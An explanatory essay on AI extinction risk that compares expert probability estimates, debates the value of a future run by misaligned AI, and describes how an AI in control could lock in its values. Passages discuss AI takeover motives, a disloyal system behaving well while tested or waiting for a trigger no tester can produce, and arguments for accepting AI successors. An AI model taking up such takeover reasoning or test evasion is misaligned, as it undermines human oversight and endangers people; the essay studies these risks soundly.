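Even people who clearly mean extinction may be talking about different periods. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimated a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly in the main text, but its opening summary gives the period as "this decade", which would leave only about four years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he gave no time limit in the statement it cites.

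The same source reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a figure of 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Such assumptions can change an estimate a lot. Christiano's 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build already allowed for people's efforts to prevent one, and he raised it to about 50% when a reader asked about a world without such efforts. A reader of Hanania's article suggested that some optimists may give low numbers because they expect governments to ban or restrict the technology, in which case it would be a mistake to cite those numbers as a reason not to restrict it.

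### The wording of public statements

The best-known public statement on the subject is a sentence from 2023, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It includes no probability or mention of takeover, and it doesn't specify whose extinction is at risk. Someone who expected a lasting takeover that left billions of people alive and well fed could think the sentence omitted the main danger.

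The International AI Safety Report 2026 addresses loss of control, which differs from extinction because people kept on a reserve by an AI would have lost control but still be alive. According to Axios, the report finds that today's systems aren't capable of causing humanity to lose control. That finding covers only existing systems, so it doesn't contradict a high estimate for the next ten years.

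News reports sometimes blur loss of control and extinction. In September 2026 Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. But a permanent loss of control includes the reserve, and in 2023 Christiano thought that about half of takeovers would leave most people alive ten years after powerful AI arrived. In 2026 he said the danger was close, but he didn't give a number or say how many people would die.

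### Which figures can be compared?

The AI Impacts medians for 2023 and 2024 can be compared because AI Impacts asked the same question of researchers from similar venues. Small changes to the question or the audience can make such a comparison unreliable. Researchers who adapted the question for the audience of a public event at Harvard found a mean of 50.5% before the event began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the AI Impacts results partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in the question, such as adding "unimpeded" in parentheses.

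LEAP's figures for slow and rapid progress can also be compared with each other. Hubinger's estimate can be compared with one that Hinton gave the BBC in the same month, because both are about everyone dying over about the same period. Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade didn't seem unreasonable.

Estimates of different outcomes can still conflict when one outcome includes the other. If AI kills everyone within ten years, more than a tenth of humanity must die in some five-year period, which would count as LEAP's catastrophe. Anyone who puts the chance of such an extinction above 10% must therefore put the chance of LEAP's catastrophe at least as high. The median LEAP expert puts it at only 5% by 2050, even with rapid AI progress. Hubinger's figure is more than twice that, for a worse outcome and a shorter period. They disagree about what will happen, so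 agreeing on definitions wouldn't resolve the conflict.

The AI Impacts median of 10% and LEAP's 10% estimate under rapid progress can't be compared in this way, because each counts outcomes that the other leaves out. Only AI Impacts counts a permanent takeover in which nobody dies, and only LEAP counts a disaster that kills a billion people but leaves the survivors in charge.

Multiplying the 10% AI Impacts figure by Greenblatt's 25% chance that a takeover causes extinction doesn't give the chance of extinction, because his 25% applies only to takeovers and the AI Impacts figure also includes extinction without one. If someone's whole 10% was for extinction by a virus that terrorists made, multiplying would wrongly cut that person's chance of extinction to 2.5%.

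## How good or bad would a future run by misaligned AI be?

How bad an AI takeover would be depends on how valuable the AI's civilisation would be. A 10% chance of takeover could therefore be a 10% chance of losing almost everything, or of losing rather little.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats both takeover by misaligned AI and human extinction as futures of roughly zero value. In an essay from the same series, he and Fin Moorhouse accept that a society run by AIs could come close to the best possible future if the AIs found the right moral view and wanted to act on it. Both claims can be true if misaligned AIs are unlikely to find and act on that view. Other writers think such AIs might do about as well as humans would, or might create something much worse than an empty universe.

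### Value fragility

Yudkowsky made the best-known case that such a future would have roughly zero value in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claimed that any future not shaped by goals inherited from human morality, reliably and in detail, "will contain almost nothing of worth". In his view, this could happen if an AI lacked just one essential part of what people value, even if it wasn't hostile to those values.

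Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but can't get bored. It finds the best experience it can have and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care what they are about, so it gives itself the sense of having helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. A mind with every human value except a concern for experience would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure this last mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

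Bostrom describes a future of enormous wealth with nobody to enjoy it. If such a future is possible, an AI could bring it about. Anyone who thinks that value requires experience would consider that future worthless.

Value fragility is the idea that losing one part of human values can destroy nearly all of the future's value. Its defenders compare this to dialling a ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% like the person you wanted.

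Yudkowsky expects readers to find this parochial. He says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures and projects he could never understand, but that wanting a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value. A paperclip maximiser, the standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, doesn't share that value and does whatever produces the most paperclips. He argues that there is no reason for a wonderful future to appear if nobody in charge wants one.

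Yudkowsky argues that a capable mind need not get bored. It has to try new things to learn, but only a limited amount of exploration is necessary. An AI could test alternatives until further tests weren't worth the effort, then repeat the best one forever. Humans happen to have evolved an appetite for novelty that outlasts its usefulness. One reader objected that a paperclip maximiser's existence wouldn't be dull, because it would have to master fusion, space travel and the dismantling of planets. But it would need to work out each of these only once, and might then spend billions of years making paperclips.

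In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky gave a "medium" probability that a paperclip maximiser would have something like pleasure and pain, and a "low" probability that it would have anything like boredom or a sense of humour. This was more than a decade before companies trained chatbots on a large part of the internet, and he was picturing a system that had improved itself from a jumble of code or that careless programmers had written.

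*On the fragility of values* offers a partial reply, arguing that values are fragile while somebody is defining them but fairly robust once the definition is complete. Suppose an AI's goal awards up to 100 points for everything humans value, plus between zero and one point for something senseless. The AI can get at least 100 points by giving humans the best possible future. Any plan that scored below 99 on human values would total less than 100 even with the full extra point, so the AI would never choose it. The senseless goal can therefore reduce the value of the future by at most one point, from 100 to 99.

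The calculation works only if the AI's goal includes all of human values and limits whatever is added to them. If the addition were an unlimited desire for paperclips, it would outweigh the human values. Yudkowsky's examples are different because those minds lack part of human values. Nobody knows whether training is more likely to leave something out or to add something.

A reader of the same argument pointed out that things can also be plentiful without anyone aiming for them. Nobody tries to maximise carbon dioxide, but the modern economy produces a lot of it. An AI's economy might likewise produce a lot of happiness as a side effect.

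### How far does fragility support fear of takeover?

In 2024 Carlsmith examined value fragility and separated several claims that people often conflate. The general claim is that if two agents' considered values differ slightly and one of them optimises the future very hard for its own values, the result will be worth little to the other. Whether people and AIs would reach the same values after enough reflection is a different question. Many kinds of mind might converge, in which case fragility would rarely matter, but it could matter enormously if they ended up slightly apart.

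Much then depends on how hard the winner optimises. Developers now try to train assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest. Like the GDP maximiser, an AI with slightly mistaken ideas of helpfulness and harm might go badly wrong only when it searches through extreme options, such as ways to rebuild a solar system. Carlsmith worries that the paperclip example makes this hard to see, because paperclips are so far from anything people value that even a mild preference for them leads to a worthless future.

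He also questions whether an AI must behave like a maximiser. It might follow rules of conduct as well as pursue outcomes, and it might get 99% of what it wants from a small share of the available resources. But an AI that values a hundred things may not value anything we value, and even if it shared one of our values, pursuing the other ninety-nine might use up the available matter.

A future run by several misaligned AIs wouldn't obviously be better than a future run by one. If the AIs divided up the stars and made paperclips, staples and drawing pins, humans would have no reason to prefer the result to paperclips alone. Carlsmith says many people expect a balance of power to produce a healthier outcome, but he doesn't have a strong argument for this.

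Fragility matters more to what an AI would do with the world than to whether it would take over. Carlsmith points out that an AI able to win easily might take over even if a human-run world would give it 99% of what it wanted, just to get the last 1%. In principle, even a virtuous AI might do so, unless its virtues included a strong aversion to taking power. Someone who rejects fragility should therefore expect a better future after a takeover, but shouldn't necessarily think a takeover is less likely.

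Fragility also gives an AI that is unsure of winning a reason to fear leaving humans in control. It may expect people with powerful technology to make a future that is as worthless to it as paperclips are to us, in which case it has little to lose by attempting a takeover that might fail. It would be less inclined to take that risk if it expected a decent share of a human-run world, or if it cared mostly about things it could get without taking over.

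### Christiano on good successors

Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes Christiano's 2018 discussion of when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. Christiano thinks people who feel we should be happy for our AI descendants, whatever they choose to do, are picturing AIs as our children, and that it would be just as accurate to picture them as corporations. An automated PepsiCo might fill the universe with some strange equivalent of profit, rather than the strange equivalent of art that automated children might produce.

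He still thought that some unaligned AIs would make good successors. By an aligned AI he means one that tries to do what its operator wants, so an AI with admirable aims of its own could be unaligned. In his deliberately implausible example, engineers build AI by simulating the Earth, letting evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then showing its people the real world and handing them control. Because they live in a computer, they might think a thousand times faster than we do and have little to fear from ecological collapse, so they could quickly overtake us. If our risk of extinction were large enough, we might prefer to let them inherit the universe.

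Christiano finds the golden rule compelling here and thinks we should treat the simulated people as we would want to be treated if we were in the simulation. He suggests releasing a civilisation with a probability equal to the chance that it would follow the same policy towards others, so a civilisation that would never release anyone else would stay inside.

One critic thought predicting this could be as hard as aligning an AI in the first place, because people in a simulation might behave well until they had real power, and the engineers couldn't simulate everything those people would later do with more powerful computers. Christiano answered that anyone able to rerun evolution could run a great many tests, including staged ones in which the simulated people believe they have already built a simulation of their own.

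Another reader asked whether such a successor was really unaligned. If we would gladly hand the universe to a successor because its people turned out to be decent, their values must already match ours in the ways we care about. This is partly a dispute about the word "aligned", but it also shows how much the example differs from an ordinary takeover. The engineers choose their successors after watching their whole history, whereas a misaligned AI that seizes power gives no one a choice, and its developers would reject its goals if they understood them.

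Christiano also thinks that what a successor wants matters much more than what it feels. Suppose an AI wants to build a certain kind of machine, and the machines happen to be conscious and happy. He doubts that this would create much value, because nobody would be trying to make the happiness plentiful or deep.

### Could the AI's civilisation be about as good as ours?

Barnett is more sympathetic to unaligned AIs. His main argument assumes total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the total welfare of all beings. On this view, it doesn't matter in itself whether the satisfied preferences belong to people or machines.

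A civilisation with an arbitrary goal could still have value. A man may get satisfaction from buying a luxury watch, though nobody thinks the watch is morally important. If an AI similarly enjoyed making paperclips, a civilisation of paperclip makers could contain a great deal of welfare. Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences even when nobody feels anything, so on their view this might be true even if the paperclip makers weren't conscious.

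Barnett suspects that consciousness arises naturally in sufficiently complex minds. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. He adds that most theories explain consciousness by how a system processes information rather than by anything special to living tissue. This is suggestive, but octopus consciousness is itself inferred from behaviour and anatomy. Octopuses and people also have nerve cells and vulnerable bodies, which a data centre lacks.

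Barnett points out that developers would probably train aligned and unaligned systems on much the same human writing. He therefore expects even an unaligned AI to have preferences roughly like human ones, rather than ones drawn at random from everything a mind could want. He grants that an AI could understand human concepts without sharing human preferences, but doesn't think extreme cases like paperclip maximising should be the default.

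Barnett also thinks human-run futures set a low standard for utilitarians. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious beings to use them, as with animals raised for meat. Many people would rather keep a wilderness than cover it with data centres full of happy minds. And if humans do align AI, he expects them to spend most of their wealth on consumption for themselves and their families. Whether the machines doing the work are conscious would then depend on which kind is cheaper to run, as it would under an unaligned AI. He concludes that, for a total utilitarian, making AIs share human preferences could be good or bad, and is plausibly about neutral.

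The most likely mistake in this argument is the assumption that people would deliberately do so little to create good lives. Suppose the available resources would be worth 100 if their owners devoted all of them to good lives, and 1 if they used them for anything else, because some of the machinery would happen to be conscious and content. An AI that never considers welfare would produce a value of 1. People who devoted just 5% of their resources to good lives would produce 5 from that share and 0.95 from the rest, or nearly six times as much. That is still far below the best possible future. MacAskill similarly expects a future in which humanity survives to be worth less than a tenth of the best feasible one. Barnett could answer that an AI might set aside a share too, since it would have learned about morality from the same books. So the comparison depends on how many altruists each civilisation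 would have and what share of its resources they would control.

A commenter on Barnett's essay objected that he pays too much attention to consumption. Members of an expanding civilisation might spend most of their time producing things, so the quality of their lives would depend largely on how the work felt. The commenter thought that a mind able to foresee the consequences of its actions might not need anything as crude as pain to motivate it, but that fear and stress could still be useful.

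Another replied that even someone who expects the two futures to be equally good should want humans to stay in control for now. If people later discover that AIs lead wonderful lives, they can let the AIs spread, whereas nobody could undo a takeover that went badly. Barnett called this an arbitrary preference for human values, because leaving the decision to humans is valuable only if they would decide well. That is a fair point about people who refuse to share power, but it doesn't show that an AI nobody chose would decide better.

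As Garfinkel noted, people who kept control might also mistreat AIs. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) say that acceptable AI development must avoid both mistreating AIs and creating AIs that threaten humanity.

### AI succession

Some people go further and argue that humans should accept AI successors. According to one reader's summary, *Varieties of doom* argues that ordinary humans can't compete with AI indefinitely, so something will succeed us and we can only influence what it is. Barnett similarly argues that people alive today can either die of old age and leave the world to the next human generation, or develop AI, which might replace them but might also let them live much longer.

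Even if some successor is inevitable, we need not accept whichever one seizes power first. A family that must eventually sell its house still has reason to lock the door against burglars. The next human generation also differs from an AI in ways that people care about, since parents raise their children over decades and children usually inherit without violence.

Yudkowsky would accept successors with no human ancestry if their lives contained things worth having, but he doubts that they would unless somebody aimed for it. Supporters of succession can reply that favouring our own species is a prejudice. This is a good reply to someone who objects to successors because they are made of silicon, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's doubt about what their lives would contain.

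| View of the AI's civilisation | What it assumes about consciousness | What it assumes about the AI's values |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: almost worthless | The AI may lack it, or may have it and repeat one experience forever | Developers will miss at least one essential value, and the AI will optimise hard for the rest |
| Christiano: some successors are good | Feelings matter less than what the successor wants | A decent history can produce decent aims, but training for something like profit need not |
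| Barnett: perhaps as good as ours | Complex minds tend to have it, or satisfied preferences are enough | Training on human writing leaves a rough likeness of human values |
| Supporters of succession: worth accepting | At least some successors can live good lives, if welfare is what matters | The successors will continue or improve on something humans care about |

Assumptions about whether an AI is conscious are separate from assumptions about its values. A conscious AI could have horrible aims, and an AI without consciousness could faithfully carry out the wishes of a kind person who died centuries ago.

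### Futures worse than an empty universe

A civilisation that can contain happiness can also contain suffering. Researchers use the term suffering risks, or s-risks, for possible futures with suffering on an astronomical scale, and a misaligned AI could bring one about without being cruel.

A misaligned AI might cause suffering simply because it is indifferent to it. Pain seems to have evolved because it is an effective way to steer an animal's behaviour, and a committee of the US National Research Council argued in 2004 that we should regard at least all vertebrates as capable of it. An AI that built billions of robots or smaller programs to work for it might give them something like pain if that made them work more efficiently. Humans might pity these workers, but empathy probably evolved in humans because they had to live together, and an AI with no equals might have no such need. This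 outcome is less likely if suffering requires a complicated sense of self, since few of the workers would then be capable of it, but if quite simple processes can suffer, there could be vast numbers of victims.

A distorted version of human values could be more dangerous than an alien goal. An AI that maximises paperclips has no particular reason to create people. An AI whose goal was to maximise the number of living humans, regardless of how they lived, might keep trillions of them in tanks. One that had learned to protect only humans might ignore the suffering of all other minds. So as an AI's goals get closer to human values, the chance of a terrible future may rise before the chance of a wonderful one does.

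Suffering could also come from threats. Suppose two powerful AIs share the universe and only one cares about humans. The indifferent AI could threaten to create millions of people and torture them unless its rival gave up some galaxies. If the rival refused, the indifferent AI might carry out the threat to make its next one more believable. These threats can work only if their target cares about the victims, so they would fail against an AI that values only paperclips.

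Each of these routes requires something specific to go wrong, and most goals give an AI no reason to want suffering for its own sake. MacAskill expects missed chances to create good things to be more common than the creation of bad things. But he also thinks that, given our moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should count for around four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness.

With weights like these, a small chance of disaster can matter a lot. On the earlier scale, where an empty universe is worth 0 and the best future 100, suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI's future contains as much suffering as the best future would contain happiness. That chance lowers the expected value of the AI's future by between 4 and 10 points. A 5% chance lowers it by between 20 and 50, so the rest of the AI's possible futures would have to be good on average to make up for it. People who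 give suffering still more weight may care about little besides this risk. One researcher with such views wrote that he could be happy with an unaligned AI's future as long as it didn't create lots more suffering.

### Would a human takeover be any better?

A human dictator with obedient AI could also lock in bad values, but his rule would be better than a misaligned AI's in some clear ways. We know that humans are conscious. Most of them love someone, enjoy music and get bored, so a human ruler would probably still have the values that Yudkowsky worries about losing. Nearly all human rulers would want at least some people to live well, and one who controlled a galaxy could easily be generous.

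However, the argument for value fragility applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith points out that if slightly different values lead to very different futures under extreme optimisation, people may have reason to fear one another's ideal futures too. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay made a similar objection in 2009, saying that human moralities vary so much that he could still be horrified by a future that preserved them.

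In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that AIs ought to follow human preferences, and note that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Such people would probably be more common among those who tried to seize the world than in the general population. One commenter on human control over superintelligence thought that people with more sadism than empathy are quite rare, and that the odds of a minimally decent ruler were good even though sociopaths are overrepresented among the powerful. But they also feared that a sadist in control could inflict permanent suffering. An AI is less likely than a human to have inherited a taste for revenge from ancestors who benefited from it, though it might have learned one from human writing.

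An AI that has taken over the world against people's wishes has already shown that its training failed in at least one important way. We should therefore judge it as one of the AIs that would seize power, rather than by today's AI assistants, which often seem more patient than the average dictator. If we compare it with a human ruler, we should likewise judge that ruler as someone who was willing and able to seize everything.

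Whether a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover may depend on how much weight we give to the worst cases. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100, and an AI takeover would certainly lead to a future worth 1. A human takeover has a 30% chance of leading to a future worth 40, a 68% chance of one worth 5, and a 2% chance of one with as much suffering as the best future has happiness. If suffering counts four times as much as happiness, the human takeover has an expected value of 7.4 and is better than the AI takeover. If suffering counts ten times as much, its expected value falls to −4.6 and the AI takeover is better. These figures are invented, but because the result can change in this way, we can't safely assume that any human ruler would be better than any AI.

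### Three views of extinction, when someone takes our place

People who agree about what the AI's civilisation would be like can still disagree about how bad it would be for humans to die out. Torres divides ethical views of extinction by superintelligence into three positions. Nearly everyone accepts that extinction is bad to the extent that it makes people suffer or kills them against their will, but the positions differ over whether the absence of humans afterwards is also bad.

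**Equivalence views** hold that extinction is bad only because of the harm done in bringing it about. Torres, who accepts a qualified version, says a disaster gets worse as more people die and stops getting worse once the last person is dead. On this view, whether the machine civilisation that follows is splendid or worthless makes no difference to how bad the killing was. It also implies that if an AI used honest arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the last person died peacefully 120 years later, the extinction would not be bad at all.

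Equivalence theorists still take an AI catastrophe seriously. Torres argues that our minds can't grasp the murder of eight billion people, and that dying out could involve a special kind of despair. People in trouble often comfort each other by saying that it isn't the end of the world, but in this case that would be false. If the AI's own workers suffered later, an equivalence theorist could also object to that, as a separate wrong done to them.

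Barnett personally holds a similar view. He thinks human extinction from AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die, and he doesn't think this would be far worse than billions of people dying of old age over several decades. Most people would see a large moral difference between murder and death from old age, even if the same number of people died.

**Further-loss views** also count what is missing once humans are gone. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99% of them dying, because only the deaths of the last 1% would prevent all future generations from existing. On these views, even a peaceful end brought about by persuasion would be a tragedy. Successors might make up for some of these losses, but which ones depends on what a person thinks has been lost.

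If AI replaced humanity, a total utilitarian would regret the lost welfare of future people, who by some estimates could number 10<sup>58</sup> if digital minds filled the reachable universe. AIs could replace that welfare only if they were conscious and happy. Someone who regrets that humans never completed a scientific theory of the universe might be satisfied if an unconscious AI completed it. The philosopher Hans Jonas valued humans as the only beings we know of who can take moral responsibility for what they do, so a replacement would have to be capable of that too. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler points to the loss of singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes. These are forms of human activity, so happy AIs could satisfy the utilitarian without replacing what Scheffler values.

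**Pro-extinctionist views** hold that a world without humans would be better than one with them. Most people who believe this still oppose killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it comes about through people choosing not to have children. Pro-extinctionists who oppose killing would condemn a violent takeover but think the world was better once nobody was left to suffer.

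AI successors also complicate the case for welcoming human extinction. Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. This reasoning seems to apply to any being that can feel pain, so a conscious AI civilisation would bring back the suffering he hoped extinction would end, possibly on a far larger scale. An AI that boiled the oceans would also defeat the aim of people who want humans gone for the sake of other species. Among futures with successors, the best one for a pessimist like Benatar may be the one Yudkowsky considers worthless, in which the machines keep working but feel nothing.

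## How could an AI in control make its values permanent?

Every judgement about whether a machine civilisation would be very good or worthless assumes that the machines' values stay roughly the same. Human rulers have seldom managed to determine what their successors want. The pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god but one, tried to erase the other gods' names, and put up monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, Egyptians gradually returned to the old religion and tore down many of the monuments.

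Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in their Forethought report that AGI would let a ruler make its values permanent, which Akhenaten failed to do. The ruler would have to preserve an exact record of its values, keep every agent that acts for it faithful to that record, and stop anything else from disrupting the arrangement. They are confident in the first and third steps but less sure of the second. They know of no credible objection to it, but they can't show that they have found every way an AI's goals might shift.

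They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely during that time. To last for trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth, survive changes in the universe over a period far longer than the universe's present age, and perhaps deal with aliens. Aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for that long, and they consider the weaker claim of at least a 20% chance fairly robust. These are estimates of what a determined ruler could do, not of whether anyone will try.

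The report is about institutions that people set up using AIs that do what their makers intend, and explicitly excludes the world after a takeover. But the three steps don't require a human in charge. The AI whose factories surround the reserve would have to take the same steps to keep its aims, though some may be harder for a misaligned AI.

### Preserving the values

Constitutions and scriptures can guide people for centuries partly because anyone can copy the text unchanged, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). But a text records only a little of what its writers thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology that appeared two thousand years later.

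Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's solution is to store whole minds. If engineers learn to emulate human brains, a ruler could leave a copy of himself to answer later questions. If they don't, an AGI could spend years learning his views and discussing unusual cases with him. This would be easier for an AI in control, which could save a copy of itself on the day it took over.

A saved mind is a long string of ones and zeros, and hardware occasionally turns a one into a zero. The simplest protection is to keep several copies of each bit and use the value that most of the copies share.

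Suppose the AI keeps 21 copies of every bit, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of going wrong in any year, independently of the others. Once a year the AI compares the copies and resets them all to the majority value. It loses a bit only if at least 11 of its copies go wrong in the same year. There are 352,716 ways to pick 11 copies out of 21, and the chance that any particular 11 all go wrong in a year is 10⁻³³, so the chance of losing a given bit in a year is about 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸.

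If the record has 10¹³ bits (a little over a terabyte) and must last 10⁹ years, there are 10²² occasions on which a majority could fail. The chance that a majority ever fails is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 290,000.

| Copies of each bit | Chance per year that the majority fails | Wrong bits to expect after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | About half of them |
| 11 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | About 4.6 million |
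| 15 | 6.4 × 10⁻²¹ | About 64 |
| 21 | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸ | Almost certainly none |

Each extra pair of copies takes only modestly more storage but makes failure at least 250 times less likely. The yearly repair matters just as much, because without it errors would pile up. After about 700 years, each copy would have a 50% chance of being wrong, so the majority would also be right only half the time.

Finnveden did a similar calculation with a more realistic error rate when a reader asked how much storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) intact for a billion years. He assumed daily repair and a failure rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 errors a day per hundred billion bits. A bit with no backup would have a 0.4% chance of lasting that long. With three copies, any one bit would almost certainly survive, but a million or so of the petabyte's bits would still be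 wrong. With five copies, there would be a 99.99% chance that the whole petabyte had no errors.

He then allowed for larger accidents, such as an earthquake that smashes the computer or a clerk who deletes the file. If the AI kept the record at five distant sites, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrecked on any given day, and replaced any loss within a day, there would be about a 99.96% chance that at least one site was working at all times. Five copies at each of five sites comes to 25 petabytes of storage for every petabyte of values. Protecting all its data this way would be a heavy burden, but the AI only needs to do so for a few crucial files, such as the minds that settle disputes.

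The AI also has to run these minds without errors. It can break a computation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass the most common answer to the next part. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a computation with a trillion operations needs about twice as much redundancy as one with a million.

This arithmetic assumes that copies fail independently. That is reasonable when a stray particle flips a single bit, but a meteor could destroy every copy in a building. Suppose an event that would corrupt most of the copies at once has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year. Over a billion years, there is a 63% chance that it happens, whether the AI has 21 copies or 21,000. For the figure of one in 290,000 to be right, the combined yearly chance of all such events would have to be far below one in 300 trillion. It is hard to see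 how anyone could show that the risk of, say, a bug in the vote-counting software is that low.

Keeping the copies far apart removes many shared causes of loss. An earthquake in Japan doesn't damage a computer in Brazil, and nothing that happens on Earth is likely to damage one on Mars. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that once the copies are far enough apart, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all. The AI's own maintenance could also destroy them all, because a faulty update sent to every site would reach every copy.

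Error correction also doesn't help a disk left in a sealed vault until its magnetism fades. Finnveden's scheme needs electricity, new hardware and something to do the repairs, so it works only while the rest of the AI's civilisation is running.

### Keeping agents faithful

Formation Research applies the error-correction argument to an autonomous AI and concludes that the AI could preserve its control without error forever. This goes well beyond what the argument supports, because a program can run without error and still reach a conclusion that changes what it does next.

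An AI that runs a solar system has to keep learning. If its goals were stored separately from everything else it knew, learning would not change them. But people's values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's might be too. Goals also depend on concepts that can change. An AI that meant to keep humans alive might learn how to upload them, decide that an upload is a human, and empty the reserve where it kept them without thinking that its goal had changed.

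People's values change when they are starving, growing old, under pressure from their neighbours, or hearing a new argument. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think these tendencies probably helped our ancestors to survive, and that developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could remove or reduce them. They accept that this might not be enough, so their Forethought report describes how an institution could keep its goals even if some of its AIs didn't.

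An AI in control could keep its values from drifting by having old copies of itself judge later decisions. Suppose an AI that has run the mines in the asteroid belt for four hundred years proposes closing a coastal reserve to make room for a launch site. The proposal may reflect something it has learned about launch sites, or a change in its values. The central AI could load a copy of itself from the day of the takeover and let that copy decide. MacAskill, in his essay for Forethought, compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the American constitution means.

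The copy hasn't had time to drift, but it has no information about the last four hundred years, and whoever briefs it could influence its decision. So the central AI might start several copies and brief each one differently. Some could advise on how to brief the others, and all of them could discuss the case before deciding.

**Resets and supervision.** For routine work, the AI could reset each worker to a thoroughly tested state every night, so that its values had at most a day to drift. Nightly resets wouldn't suit an AI that runs asteroid mines, because it needs to remember what it did last year. Other AIs could supervise it instead. They would know less about mining and couldn't always tell whether a decision was the best one, but they could veto anything disastrous, such as putting an asteroid on course to hit the ruling AI's headquarters. Similarly, an AI doing research might spend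 months on a problem while copies of it that had spent only a few hours on the problem approved each new idea.

**Majority decisions.** If drift is random, the AI can have many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same case and follow the majority. Suppose nine judges each have a 5% chance of having drifted toward the wrong answer. If they drift independently, the majority will be wrong about once in 30,000 cases. If instead there is a 5% chance that a clever but mistaken argument persuades all nine, the majority will be wrong once in 20 cases, as often as a single judge. The independence problem is probably worse for minds than for memory chips, because copies of one mind are likely to fall for the same arguments.

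Before trusting a new or suspect system, the AI could test its loyalty by putting it through thousands of simulated crises and watching its behaviour. A disloyal system might behave well because it realised it was being tested. But if the testers were at least as capable as the system, they should be able to spot whatever would give the test away. To build something more capable than itself, the AI could make each new version only slightly stronger than the last and have many testers examine it.

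But testers can't create every situation. Some enormous numbers are practically impossible to split into their prime factors, but anyone who is shown the factors can check them in a moment. A disloyal system could behave perfectly until it saw the factors of one such number, and no test would catch it because no tester could produce them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising a system whenever something so unusual turns up, or reading its intentions from its internal workings. The second method needs far better tools than existed when they wrote. With a lot of work, a team at OpenAI had understood one small part of one neural network in detail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hoped that large numbers of AGIs could work out a whole network this way, and thought it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

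Such tools could also let a supervisor watch for signs that another system's goals had changed, without exposing the supervisor to the argument that changed them. This would help with the nine judges, because the argument couldn't persuade a supervisor that never received it.

**Refusing to think about some things.** If an AI found that certain kinds of reasoning tended to change its values, it could forbid them. It could use a crude filter if it didn't mind what it missed. When a reader asked how a civilisation could filter out every dangerous thought, Finnveden answered that it could be unreasonably conservative, though he added that this seemed like a bad idea. Most AIs would do only their own narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything that looked like ethics or philosophy.

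A still more cautious AI could stop technology and society from changing at all. It would then have very little left to learn, so little would cause its values to drift. But if it stopped technological progress too early, it might never be able to leave the Earth, and it would die when the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

Whether an AI refuses to do philosophy could matter a great deal. Perhaps all minds that think about ethics for long enough end up wanting much the same things. If so, an AI could keep an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, for a billion years only if it refused to think about ethics.

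Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that, with all these methods together, an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. They are right to be much less confident about this than about error correction. Nobody has yet built an AI that anyone could trust to keep its goals through a decade of independent work, so a list of proposals is unlikely to settle whether an AI could keep them for a million years.

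### Preventing disruption

Even a ruler with perfectly loyal servants can die or be overthrown. Most regimes have ended because a leader died, a new technology changed society, the population rebelled or outsiders intervened. MacAskill's essay extends the original argument with a list of developments that could remove these causes one by one.

A ruler who never aged would avoid the changes that come with succession. Kim Il Sung's successors in North Korea tried to continue his system unchanged, but Formation Research notes that each new leader differed in personality, health and abilities. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind and then staffing the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

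It is unclear how much longer a regime's values would last if its leaders didn't age. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that if people didn't age, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer. Both could be right, since most dictators presumably lose power long before they would die of old age, while the Soviet and Chinese communist parties outlasted their leaders.

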